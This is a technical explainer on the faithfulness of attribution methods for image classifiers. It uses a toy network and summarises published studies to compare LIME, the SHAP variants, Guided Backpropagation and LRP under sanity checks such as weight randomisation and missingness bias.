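Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The default software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues instead used a selection method called lasso to choose a fixed number of superpixels, and fitted coefficients only for those. LIME then highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network.

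On the toy network, suppose the unaltered input has a weight of 1, the copies with one input off have 1/2 each, and the copy with both off has 1/4. Turning x₁ on raises the score by 1 when x₂ is on and by 0 when x₂ is off. Copies with x₂ on have twice the weight of those with x₂ off, so x₁'s coefficient is (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·0 = 0.67. By the same calculation, x₂'s coefficient is (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·1 = 1.67. With its intercept of −0.44, the linear model predicts 1.89 for the unaltered input, but the true score is 2. LIME's coefficients approximate the score and need not add up to it.

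The L in LIME stands for "local", but the default settings produce few copies that resemble the original. LIME weights each copy by exp(−(1 − √r)² / (2ν²)), where r is the fraction of superpixels still on and ν is 0.25. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels missing gets a weight of 0.98, and one with half missing gets 0.50. But when 60 superpixels each have an even chance of being off, nearly every copy has between a third and two thirds of them missing. A sample of 1,000 copies will usually include none with less than a quarter missing, so the linear model mostly describes how the classifier responds to images with about half their superpixels missing. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly chose how many superpixels to keep as well as which ones, which makes lightly altered copies more common.

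### What LIME recovers from simple classifiers

Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether LIME gives sensible answers for classifiers simple enough to analyse exactly. They proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and derived a formula for those values. If all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the difference between the average output with that superpixel on and the average output overall. For the toy network, this gives 2·(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 for x₁ and 2·(1.5 − 0.75) = 1.5 for x₂.

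One of their test classifiers outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, if the whole shape is inside one superpixel, that superpixel correctly gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), however much of the shape it contains. A superpixel that overlaps the shape at only one corner therefore gets about the same coefficient as one that contains nearly all of it, and LIME colours every pixel in both.

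For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and the fill. This formula resembles Integrated Gradients, so Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME on real networks with Integrated Gradients summed within each superpixel. They listed each method's top five superpixels and measured agreement as the number on both lists divided by the number on either. Agreement for small colour pictures was 0.99 with a network of one hidden layer and 0.71 with one of 12 layers. For ImageNet photographs it was 0.43 with MobileNetV2 and 0.35 with Inception v3, compared with about 0.05 for a random list. An agreement of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels.

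These results rule out some basic faults in LIME, but they don't show that its maps of deep networks are faithful. The exact results cover only simple classifiers, and two methods can agree on the wrong superpixels. The guarantee also requires far too many copies to be usable, because the number includes the factor e^(4/ν²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default ν. In practice, 1,000 copies were enough to match the predicted coefficients on handwritten digits.

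### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the patches are the players and the class score is the payoff. We start with every patch off, switch the patches on one at a time, and note how much each one changes the score. A patch's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all possible orders.

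The toy network has two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 0 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, which sum to the score of 2. For d patches the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of patches without i, |S| is the number of patches in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those patches are on.

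Lundberg and Lee justify this choice by three properties. Local accuracy means that the values and the baseline score add up to the classifier's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a patch contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other patches, the patch's value can't fall. Among explanations that are linear in the on/off variables, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's 1.89 on the toy network violates local accuracy.

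The three properties determine how to divide the scores in the table, but they don't define what it means for a pixel to be "off". Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the classifier's expected output given the visible pixels, which requires averaging over the values the hidden pixels could plausibly have had. This is rarely practical, so implementations usually assume that hidden and visible pixels are independent, or replace the hidden pixels with a single fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on this choice.

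Sixty superpixels have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so Kernel SHAP tests a sample of them and fits a linear model, as LIME does. It uses different weights:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

Here s is the number of patches that are on, and C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches from d. With ten patches, a copy with one patch on or one patch off has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five on has a weight of 0.0014. The complete and empty pictures would have infinite weight, so the method requires the linear model to match the classifier's output exactly on both. If the method uses every combination of patches, the linear model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

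In the toy network, matching the empty picture makes the intercept 0, and matching the complete input makes the two coefficients add up to 2. The other two copies, which have equal weights, score 0 with x₁ alone and 1 with x₂ alone. Coefficients of 0 and 1 would fit these copies but add up to only 1. The best fit splits the missing 1 equally between the coefficients, which again gives 0.5 and 1.5.

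LIME with equal weights also gives 0.5 and 1.5, but it can differ from SHAP when there are more than two patches. Suppose a score of 1 requires ten patches to be present together, and a watermark elsewhere independently adds 0.01. SHAP gives each of the ten patches 0.1, while LIME with equal weights gives each about 0.002 given enough copies, and so ranks the watermark first. Yet removing any one of the ten patches from the original picture lowers the score a hundred times as much as removing the watermark. LIME's values for the ten patches are so small because only about one in 1,000 of its copies contains all ten.

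### Four algorithms called SHAP

Studies of image classifiers that report results for "SHAP" may have used any of at least four algorithms. Kernel SHAP on superpixels is the closest to LIME. Partition SHAP is the SHAP software package's default for images when used with the package's own image masker. It arranges the picture in a hierarchy of blocks, divides the credit among large blocks, and then divides each block's share among the smaller blocks inside it. Game theorists call the results Owen values. The package makes the blocks by cutting the picture along horizontal and vertical lines, and fills hidden areas by blurring or by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the gap.

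According to the SHAP documentation, the number of runs needed for the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of features if the hierarchy is balanced. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would still need billions of runs, so users set a limit. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500. With a limited number of runs, Partition SHAP often leaves credit on whole blocks, as SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes. A broad patch of colour may therefore result from a low limit rather than from a classifier that uses the whole area. *SHAPBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing hierarchical methods for ignoring the structure of the image and proposes hierarchies that follow it.

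Gradient SHAP, also called expected gradients, adapts Integrated Gradients by replacing the single baseline with a collection of background pictures. It makes many random draws, each of a background picture and a point on the path from that picture to the photograph, and averages the results. The SHAP package uses 200 draws by default and adds no noise. *GradientShap*, the version in the Captum library, adds random noise to the photograph, as SmoothGrad does.

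Deep SHAP compares the picture with a background picture and gives each unit a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. The SHAP package averages the result over a selection of background pictures.

On the toy network with a background of zero, x₁ is larger than x₂ all along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so unit b stays on and the gradient remains (0, 2). Multiplying this gradient by the input also gives (0, 2), so Gradient SHAP without noise assigns x₁ an attribution of zero. Deep SHAP gives the same result if it treats each ReLU separately, because each unit's output changes by as much as its input, making every multiplier 1.

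| Method, with a baseline of zero | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Exact Shapley values, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP without noise | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deep SHAP | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All versions of SHAP divide the same total of 2, but some give x₁ a share and others give it none. Lundberg and Lee present Deep SHAP as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but the toy network is not linear over this range.

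### Patches that contain too much, and lists that are too short

A map made of patches can be no more precise than the patches. If a superpixel contains both the husky's ear and the snow behind it, LIME and Kernel SHAP must give them the same score, so if only the ear matters, the map also highlights the snow. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's automatic division fails when something partly covers the object or when the image is noisy, and that it favours sharp boundaries, which are often missing in medical images. The LIMEcraft method lets the user outline the object by hand, which helps only with features the user has thought of. Partition SHAP's rectangles usually cross the outline of an object until they become small.

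Some features are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching off a few superpixels leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no patch stands out.

LIME's usual display can add a further error because it shows a fixed number of patches, such as five. If the classifier depends on twelve patches, the map leaves out seven. If it depends on two, LIME fills the other three places with the irrelevant patches that have the highest estimated coefficients. Their true coefficients are zero, but estimates from 1,000 copies vary slightly around zero. Printing the coefficients next to the picture would reveal the problem, since two would be large and three close to zero. Displaying only positive coefficients also hides the evidence against the class.

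### The fill is part of the picture

On the toy network, changing the fill value can make the whole heat map zero. Suppose "off" means a brightness of 1 instead of 0. Input x₂ is already 1, so switching it off changes nothing. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 leaves the score at 2. All four cases now have a score of 2, so both LIME and exact SHAP give (0, 0).

Garreau and Mardaoui likewise conclude from their formula that an important superpixel can get a coefficient near zero if the fill resembles it. LIME's default fill, the superpixel's average colour, makes this likely for uniform areas. A patch of snow would be filled with white, so a classifier that recognises snow by its whiteness would hardly react, and the map would leave the snow out. A grey fill would remove the whiteness but could serve as evidence for a class that often appears against grey, such as a road vehicle.

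*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) objects that greyed-out copies look unrealistic, and proposes LIME-G, a variant of LIME in which a generative model fills in the missing region. The copies look more natural, but a generative model filling a gap in a snowfield will probably paint snow, which leaves the feature under test in the image.

### Missingness bias

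In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how the fill itself affects a network's predictions. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out some of them and ran the results through ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The network classified a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Across 10,000 photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least conspicuous squares were blacked out first. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class.

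LIME attributes every change in the classifier's output to the content it removed, so its heat map can be misleading if the black squares that replace this content caused the change. In that case, LIME assigns the most importance to the patches whose black squares change the output most.

Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same photographs with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For ResNet-50, the top patches under two different colours agreed only slightly more often than randomly chosen patches. They then removed the top patches of four maps: ResNet-50's own, one from another ResNet-50 trained with a different seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. Removing the patches changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate for all four maps.

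A vision transformer processes the picture as a set of patches, so the experimenters could delete patches without filling the holes. Its predictions remained stable or at least reasonable, and its own LIME map was better than the other three. ResNet-50 also passed this test after retraining on pictures with half of their squares blacked out. However, a user who retrains the network gets an explanation of the retrained network instead of the original.

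The eight pure colours are harsher than LIME's default fill, and the main experiments used squares instead of superpixels. However, Jain and colleagues found a similar bias with the average colour of the dataset, with random colours and with superpixels. Blurring reduced the bias but does not remove all the information in a picture, since people could still roughly recognise some fully blurred pictures. The comparison of four maps is harder to interpret for ResNet-50 because the test itself blacks out squares, so a good map might have scored badly. The transformer's maps involved no fill and could not vary with its colour, so their perfect agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. Jain and colleagues did not test SHAP, but Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP also run the classifier on partly hidden pictures and are open to the same bias.

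### What a SHAP score cannot reveal

Even with a perfect fill and unlimited computing time, SHAP would not show how the score responds to small changes in the input. Suppose a classifier has one input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one version, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x does. In another, it rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1. SHAP gives x a credit of 1 in both versions because the score is 1 higher than at the baseline and there is no other input to share the credit. But lowering x slightly from 1 reduces the score in the first version and raises it in the second.

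Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if every feature gets the score it would get alone when the classifier is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Shapley-value SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. LIME generally does not, because its coefficients need not add up to the difference in output.

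The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when a feature changes within some range around its current value. For any two responses the user might want to tell apart, there are two networks, one showing each response, that receive the same score. The proof fixes the network's behaviour inside the range and adjusts the function between that range and the baseline to produce the required score. A rule based on the score alone therefore can't guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its rate of false alarms, so it can't guarantee better results than guessing. But the plain gradient always answers the question correctly if the change is small enough.

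The proof requires a baseline that reaches outside the range in question and a class of models flexible enough to contain the bent functions, which includes reasonably large ReLU networks but not linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so using patches does not avoid it. But it is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce networks that compute the bent functions. It also does not address the question SHAP was designed to answer, which is how to share out the difference between the picture and the baseline.

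Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three collections of small images to see whether trained networks behave better than the theorem allows. They varied single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and tested whether the attribution scores predicted whether raising or lowering the pixel would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. The experiment did not include Guided Backpropagation or LRP.

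These image results are weak evidence against SHAP in particular, because the gradient failed as well. They are also limited evidence about LIME as most people use it, because the experiment's LIME added random noise to individual pixels, without superpixels, and fitted its linear model to only 100 copies. The SHAP version tested hides blocks of pixels. The results on tabular data, which had far fewer features, fit the theory better. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near chance in almost all cases, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

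Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the classifier on many altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that, if the classifier's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it depends on ten pixels of a suspected watermark. The test would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, but the user has to suspect the watermark first. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. If a classifier needs ten patches together, one score for the group would be easier to interpret than ten scores of 0.1.

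## Scrambling the classifier's weights

A user can test a heat map without suspecting any particular feature, by keeping the image the same, changing the classifier and checking that the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues designed two such tests.

### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, the experimenters replace the weights in a trained network's top layer, the one nearest the class scores, with random numbers and recompute the heat map. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing the network learnt remains. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact.

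The second test uses a new network trained on randomly shuffled labels, so a picture of a shoe may be labelled "coat". Training continues until the network has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. The network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, whose weights they randomised in 17 steps, and on two small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used several measures to compare the maps from before and after randomisation. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches,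 and equals 1 for identical maps. Another measure compares the directions of edges. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They did not test LIME or SHAP, and they covered LRP only indirectly, because its basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were randomized. They changed somewhat when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

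The finding that Guided Backpropagation maps did not change at all was partly due to a bug in the original code. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the bug kept the maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. This part of the result matters most because the last layer determines each class's score.

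Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost at once, while the rank correlation of absolute values and the SSIM stayed high. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the picture can stay visible even when the gradient is noise. In one example, a viewer could still make out a bird in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized.

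*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between Integrated Gradients maps before and after scrambling was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards. The same pattern held for Gradient SHAP and a version of Deep SHAP. This is the main evidence on how SHAP responds to scrambling, but it covers only the gradient-based versions and about ten images. The paper recommends comparing the maps with and without the multiplication.

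Parts of the image can correctly remain visible in the map after the weights are scrambled. If the baseline is black, a black pixel contributes nothing to the score whatever the weights are, so its attribution should stay at zero. But a viewer may see a bird in the map and mistakenly conclude that the network found one.

### Guided Backpropagation and edge detectors

An edge detector would fail both tests completely because it marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar.

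"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" suggests why an explanation can resemble the output of an edge detector, using a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area the units are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, so the gradient changes. Even the plain gradient therefore draws edges in this network without any training. Looking like an edge detector is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a trained network may really rely on edges. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that it still draws edges after scrambling the weights has made the class scores meaningless.

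In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained how Guided Backpropagation can reproduce a photograph from an untrained network. They analysed a network with many small random filters, a ReLU and random weights leading to the class scores. A filter is active at a patch of the photograph only if its weighted sum there is positive, meaning that the filter points at least slightly in the patch's direction. Averaging all the active filters cancels their other components and leaves an image that looks like the patch.

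The plain gradient adds up the active filters with random positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels out and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the remaining filters add up to the patch. The same happens at every other patch, so the map reproduces the photograph. Choosing another class only replaces one set of random positive weights with another. By their theorem, the map approximates the input for every class if there are enough filters. For 3 × 3 colour filters, on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1.

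Guided Backpropagation needs small filters to recover the input image from a network with random weights. With 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, it produced a recognisable tabby cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. In a network whose hidden units were each connected to every pixel, 70,000 units produced a worse image than 64 small filters did.

Trained weights aren't random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that the trained filters of the first layers respond mainly to edges and later ones to particular patterns, and that patches without these get blocked. The result is a partial copy of the photograph, with a clean background. They supported this with three experiments on a trained VGG-16:

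- For each of 10,000 photographs they picked two classes at random and compared the maps. The plain gradient's maps differed far more than those of Guided Backpropagation.
- They altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, and the Guided Backpropagation map hardly at all.
- They kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers above them. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked almost the same as with the complete trained network.

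The last experiment is the most informative because it locates the problem. Training the convolutional layers changes the map, so Guided Backpropagation is more than an edge detector, and the paper's conclusion that it does "nothing but (partial) image recovery" goes a little too far. A map can show which patterns the convolutional layers pass on, but it contains almost nothing about how the layers above use them to choose between a wolf and a husky.

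### Why LRP can lose the class

In the toy network we can see the same failure by changing a single weight. The score was a − b, and at the input (2, 1) it was 2. If we change the weight of unit b from −1 to −5, the score becomes 3 − 5 = −2, and the network now counts as strong evidence against the class what it used to count as weak evidence. The maps respond as follows:

| Method | Map with weight −1 | Map with weight −5 |
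|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (−4, 6) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | (0.08, 1.92) | (−3.61, 5.61) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 2) | (−8, 6) |
| LRP, z-plus rule | (1.33, 0.67) | (−1.33, −0.67) |
| Exact Shapley values, baseline zero | (0.5, 1.5) | (−5.5, 3.5) |

Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule both ignore unit b, regardless of the size of its negative weight. Under z-plus, the relevance to distribute is now −2, so every value in the map changes sign but keeps its magnitude. If the software draws absolute values, the two z-plus maps are identical.

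The toy network has only one hidden layer. Sixt and colleagues showed that the z-plus rule loses more of the class with every layer it passes through. Under this rule each unit divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that unit A sends 70 per cent of its relevance to the first of two lower units and 30 per cent to the second, while unit B sends 40 and 60 per cent. These shares are the columns of the matrix [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]. If one class puts all its relevance on A and another puts all of it on B, and every layer has the same matrix, the relevance spreads like this:

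| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.575 and 0.425 | 0.567 and 0.433 | 0.0081 |

Each layer mixes the two streams, and after four layers a viewer could not tell the maps apart. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. The same pattern then comes out at the bottom whatever relevance enters at the top, except for a scale factor that disappears when software rescales the map for display. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices behaves this way under fairly mild conditions. One is that no two columns are at right angles, as they would be if two units had no inputs in common. Small convolutional filters at distant positions share no inputs, so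 convergence across a whole picture is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Under the basic rule, the toy network's unit a sends shares of 2/3 and 1/3 to the inputs, and unit b sends 2 and −1. If these pairs are the columns of a matrix, the columns differ by 1.33, and applying the matrix four times would increase the difference to 3.16. Under the z-plus rule, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 for a and 1 and 0 for b, and four applications would shrink the difference from 0.33 to 0.01.

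In a real network, this convergence can make the maps for different classes almost identical. Sixt and colleagues used z-plus LRP on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371. They then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 photographs, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. To trace the convergence layer by layer, they also sent random relevance into the top of each network and measured how nearly parallel the resulting vectors became at lower layers.

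| Method | Does the relevance converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| LRP, z-plus rule | Yes, among the fastest, even in the six-layer network |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | Yes |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 5 and β = 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP composite | Only in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, but across the whole picture on ResNet-50 |
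| Guided Backpropagation | Yes, but through a different mechanism |

The result for DeepLIFT counts in favor of Deep SHAP, which builds on it. Sixt and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP can't become insensitive to the class in this way, because they use either the true gradient or only the classifier's outputs. However, LIME's superpixel outlines come from the photograph, so scrambling the weights would not change them.

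On VGG-16, the composite's basic rule in the fully connected layers still lets the class affect which regions become bright. This agrees with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that the composite separated a cat from a dog. Below those layers the relevance converges, so the class can brighten or darken a region but can't change which details stand out within it. A user of this version could reasonably trust the map to show which animal mattered, but would have less reason to trust it to show whether the fur or the outline did. ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers to preserve the difference between classes. It averages each feature map over a 7 × 7 grid before classifying, and a few 3 × 3 filters can mix information across that entire grid.

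How much this matters depends on the application. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used z-plus LRP on brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. Local patterns are enough to predict the disease, and healthy and diseased tissue don't compete within one scan as a cat and a dog do in one photograph. Sixt and colleagues suspect the fault went unnoticed for so long partly because the usual image datasets show one object per picture.

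### Noise passes the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended the methods that had failed. Binder is one of the inventors of LRP, and several co-authors helped to develop it. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they object to treating a bigger change in the map as a sign of a better method.

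Part of their argument concerns the similarity measures. One factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps consist of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues proved that, unless the covariance is negative, nothing scores better than uncorrelated noise. They proved the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared error.

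Noise can make a method appear to respond strongly to the weights even when its only stable content ignores them. Suppose a method draws the same outline of the object whatever the weights, and adds fresh noise to each map with four times the variance of the outline. The covariance of two such maps is the variance of the outline, which is a fifth of each map's total variance, so their correlation is about 0.2. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, and SmoothGrad's averaging only partly reduces this. The test therefore favours gradients over the smoother maps of LRP and Guided Backpropagation.

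It is still easy for researchers to read too much into the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the weights of a new kind of transformer, finds a low correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the weights as its seed, would also have produced a low correlation. In the conference version of their reply, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) add that tuning a method's settings on this test may select for noise.

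### Scrambling leaves much of the network intact

The other part of the reply is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers working as before. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether or not they are randomised. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16 and found that LRP maps of a fish, a golf ball and a church kept much of their structure. The dark areas were largely those where the first twelve layers had responded weakly.

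Large activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. A theorem in the paper concerns two groups with the same number of units, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the group with larger activations adds a positive amount to the next unit, the chance that the other group adds more is at most about 3 per cent. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore probably dominate the scrambled network's output too, and a faithful map should still highlight them.

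In residual networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The classifier had changed only a little, so the map should not have changed much either. LRP could show the two routes separately. The relevance that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker relevance that came through the randomised layer changed.

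These arguments explain why a good map may retain some similarity, but not why it should retain nearly all of it. They explain the cat and dog maps even less well, since no weights were scrambled to make them. Both classes use the same lower layers, so the two maps should share some dark areas. But the network computes a different score for each class from the activations, and a difference of 0.000371 between the maps is too small to reflect that. Noise can't explain the failure either, because z-plus maps contain little of it.

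### Guided Backpropagation does better when regions are blurred

The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a different experiment, which used the first 1,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Binder and colleagues took the 30 squares that each map scored highest and replaced them one by one with the same squares from a blurred copy. They rated a map as better if the probability fell faster. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, with squares 8 and 15 pixels wide. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although those three had done much better than them in the scrambling test. The experiment did not include SmoothGrad, LIME or SHAP.

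This is an advantage for a user who wants to know which regions the prediction depends on. Both results can hold, because the blurring experiment tests the explanation for one class per photograph, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object. Blurring removes texture and sharp detail, so a map that highlights the detailed parts of the main object will mark squares that matter, even if it would have marked the same squares for any other class. An edge detector might have scored well for the same reason and would have been a useful addition. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred patches also make the pictures somewhat unnatural, and they don't present the test as a perfect criterion.

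The two experiments support different uses. Guided Backpropagation may show where the important detail lies in a photograph of a husky better than the raw gradient does. A user who wants to know why the wolf score differs from the husky score would do better with a method whose map changes with the class being explained.

### Pictures with something to ignore

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of test images. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, there is nothing but the digit to respond to. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network will respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the explanation method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the network learns and which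 images the experimenters use to compare the maps.

They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should produce different maps, and tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation on them. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle next to some digits, and trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. Each reached 99 per cent accuracy. In a third, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77 per cent.

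Guided Backpropagation passed each time. For the image with the espresso and the baboon, its map highlighted only the espresso after the network was fine-tuned, but highlighted both before fine-tuning and when the network was random. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and published examples without similarity scores, but the differences they describe are large.

This disproves the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't show that the method can tell classes apart, because the irrelevant object in all these tasks was irrelevant to every class. A network that never needs to recognise baboons can learn to suppress them in its convolutional layers, and Guided Backpropagation, which responds to those layers, will then leave the baboons dark. A harder test would have been to show an espresso and a banana together, both from the relevant group, and produce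 a map for each. Smilkov and colleagues' comparison of classes within one picture was closer to this, and Guided Backpropagation did worst in it.

### Repairing the test, and repairing the maps

Binder and colleagues suggest using the scrambling test only to decide whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also propose leaving out the pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both corrections depend on the network's design, so the test would lose its main advantage, which is that anyone can apply it to any network.

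Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the noise instead. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing it, much as SmoothGrad does. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up, so that no intact lower layers remain to pass on activations. As expected, maps from gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, looked more similar before and after scrambling than without the averaging. Guided Backpropagation and z-plus LRP hardly changed.

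After the correction, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The objection is therefore correct in principle, but the kind of noise that 50 copies can remove explains only roughly a tenth of the gap between the methods.

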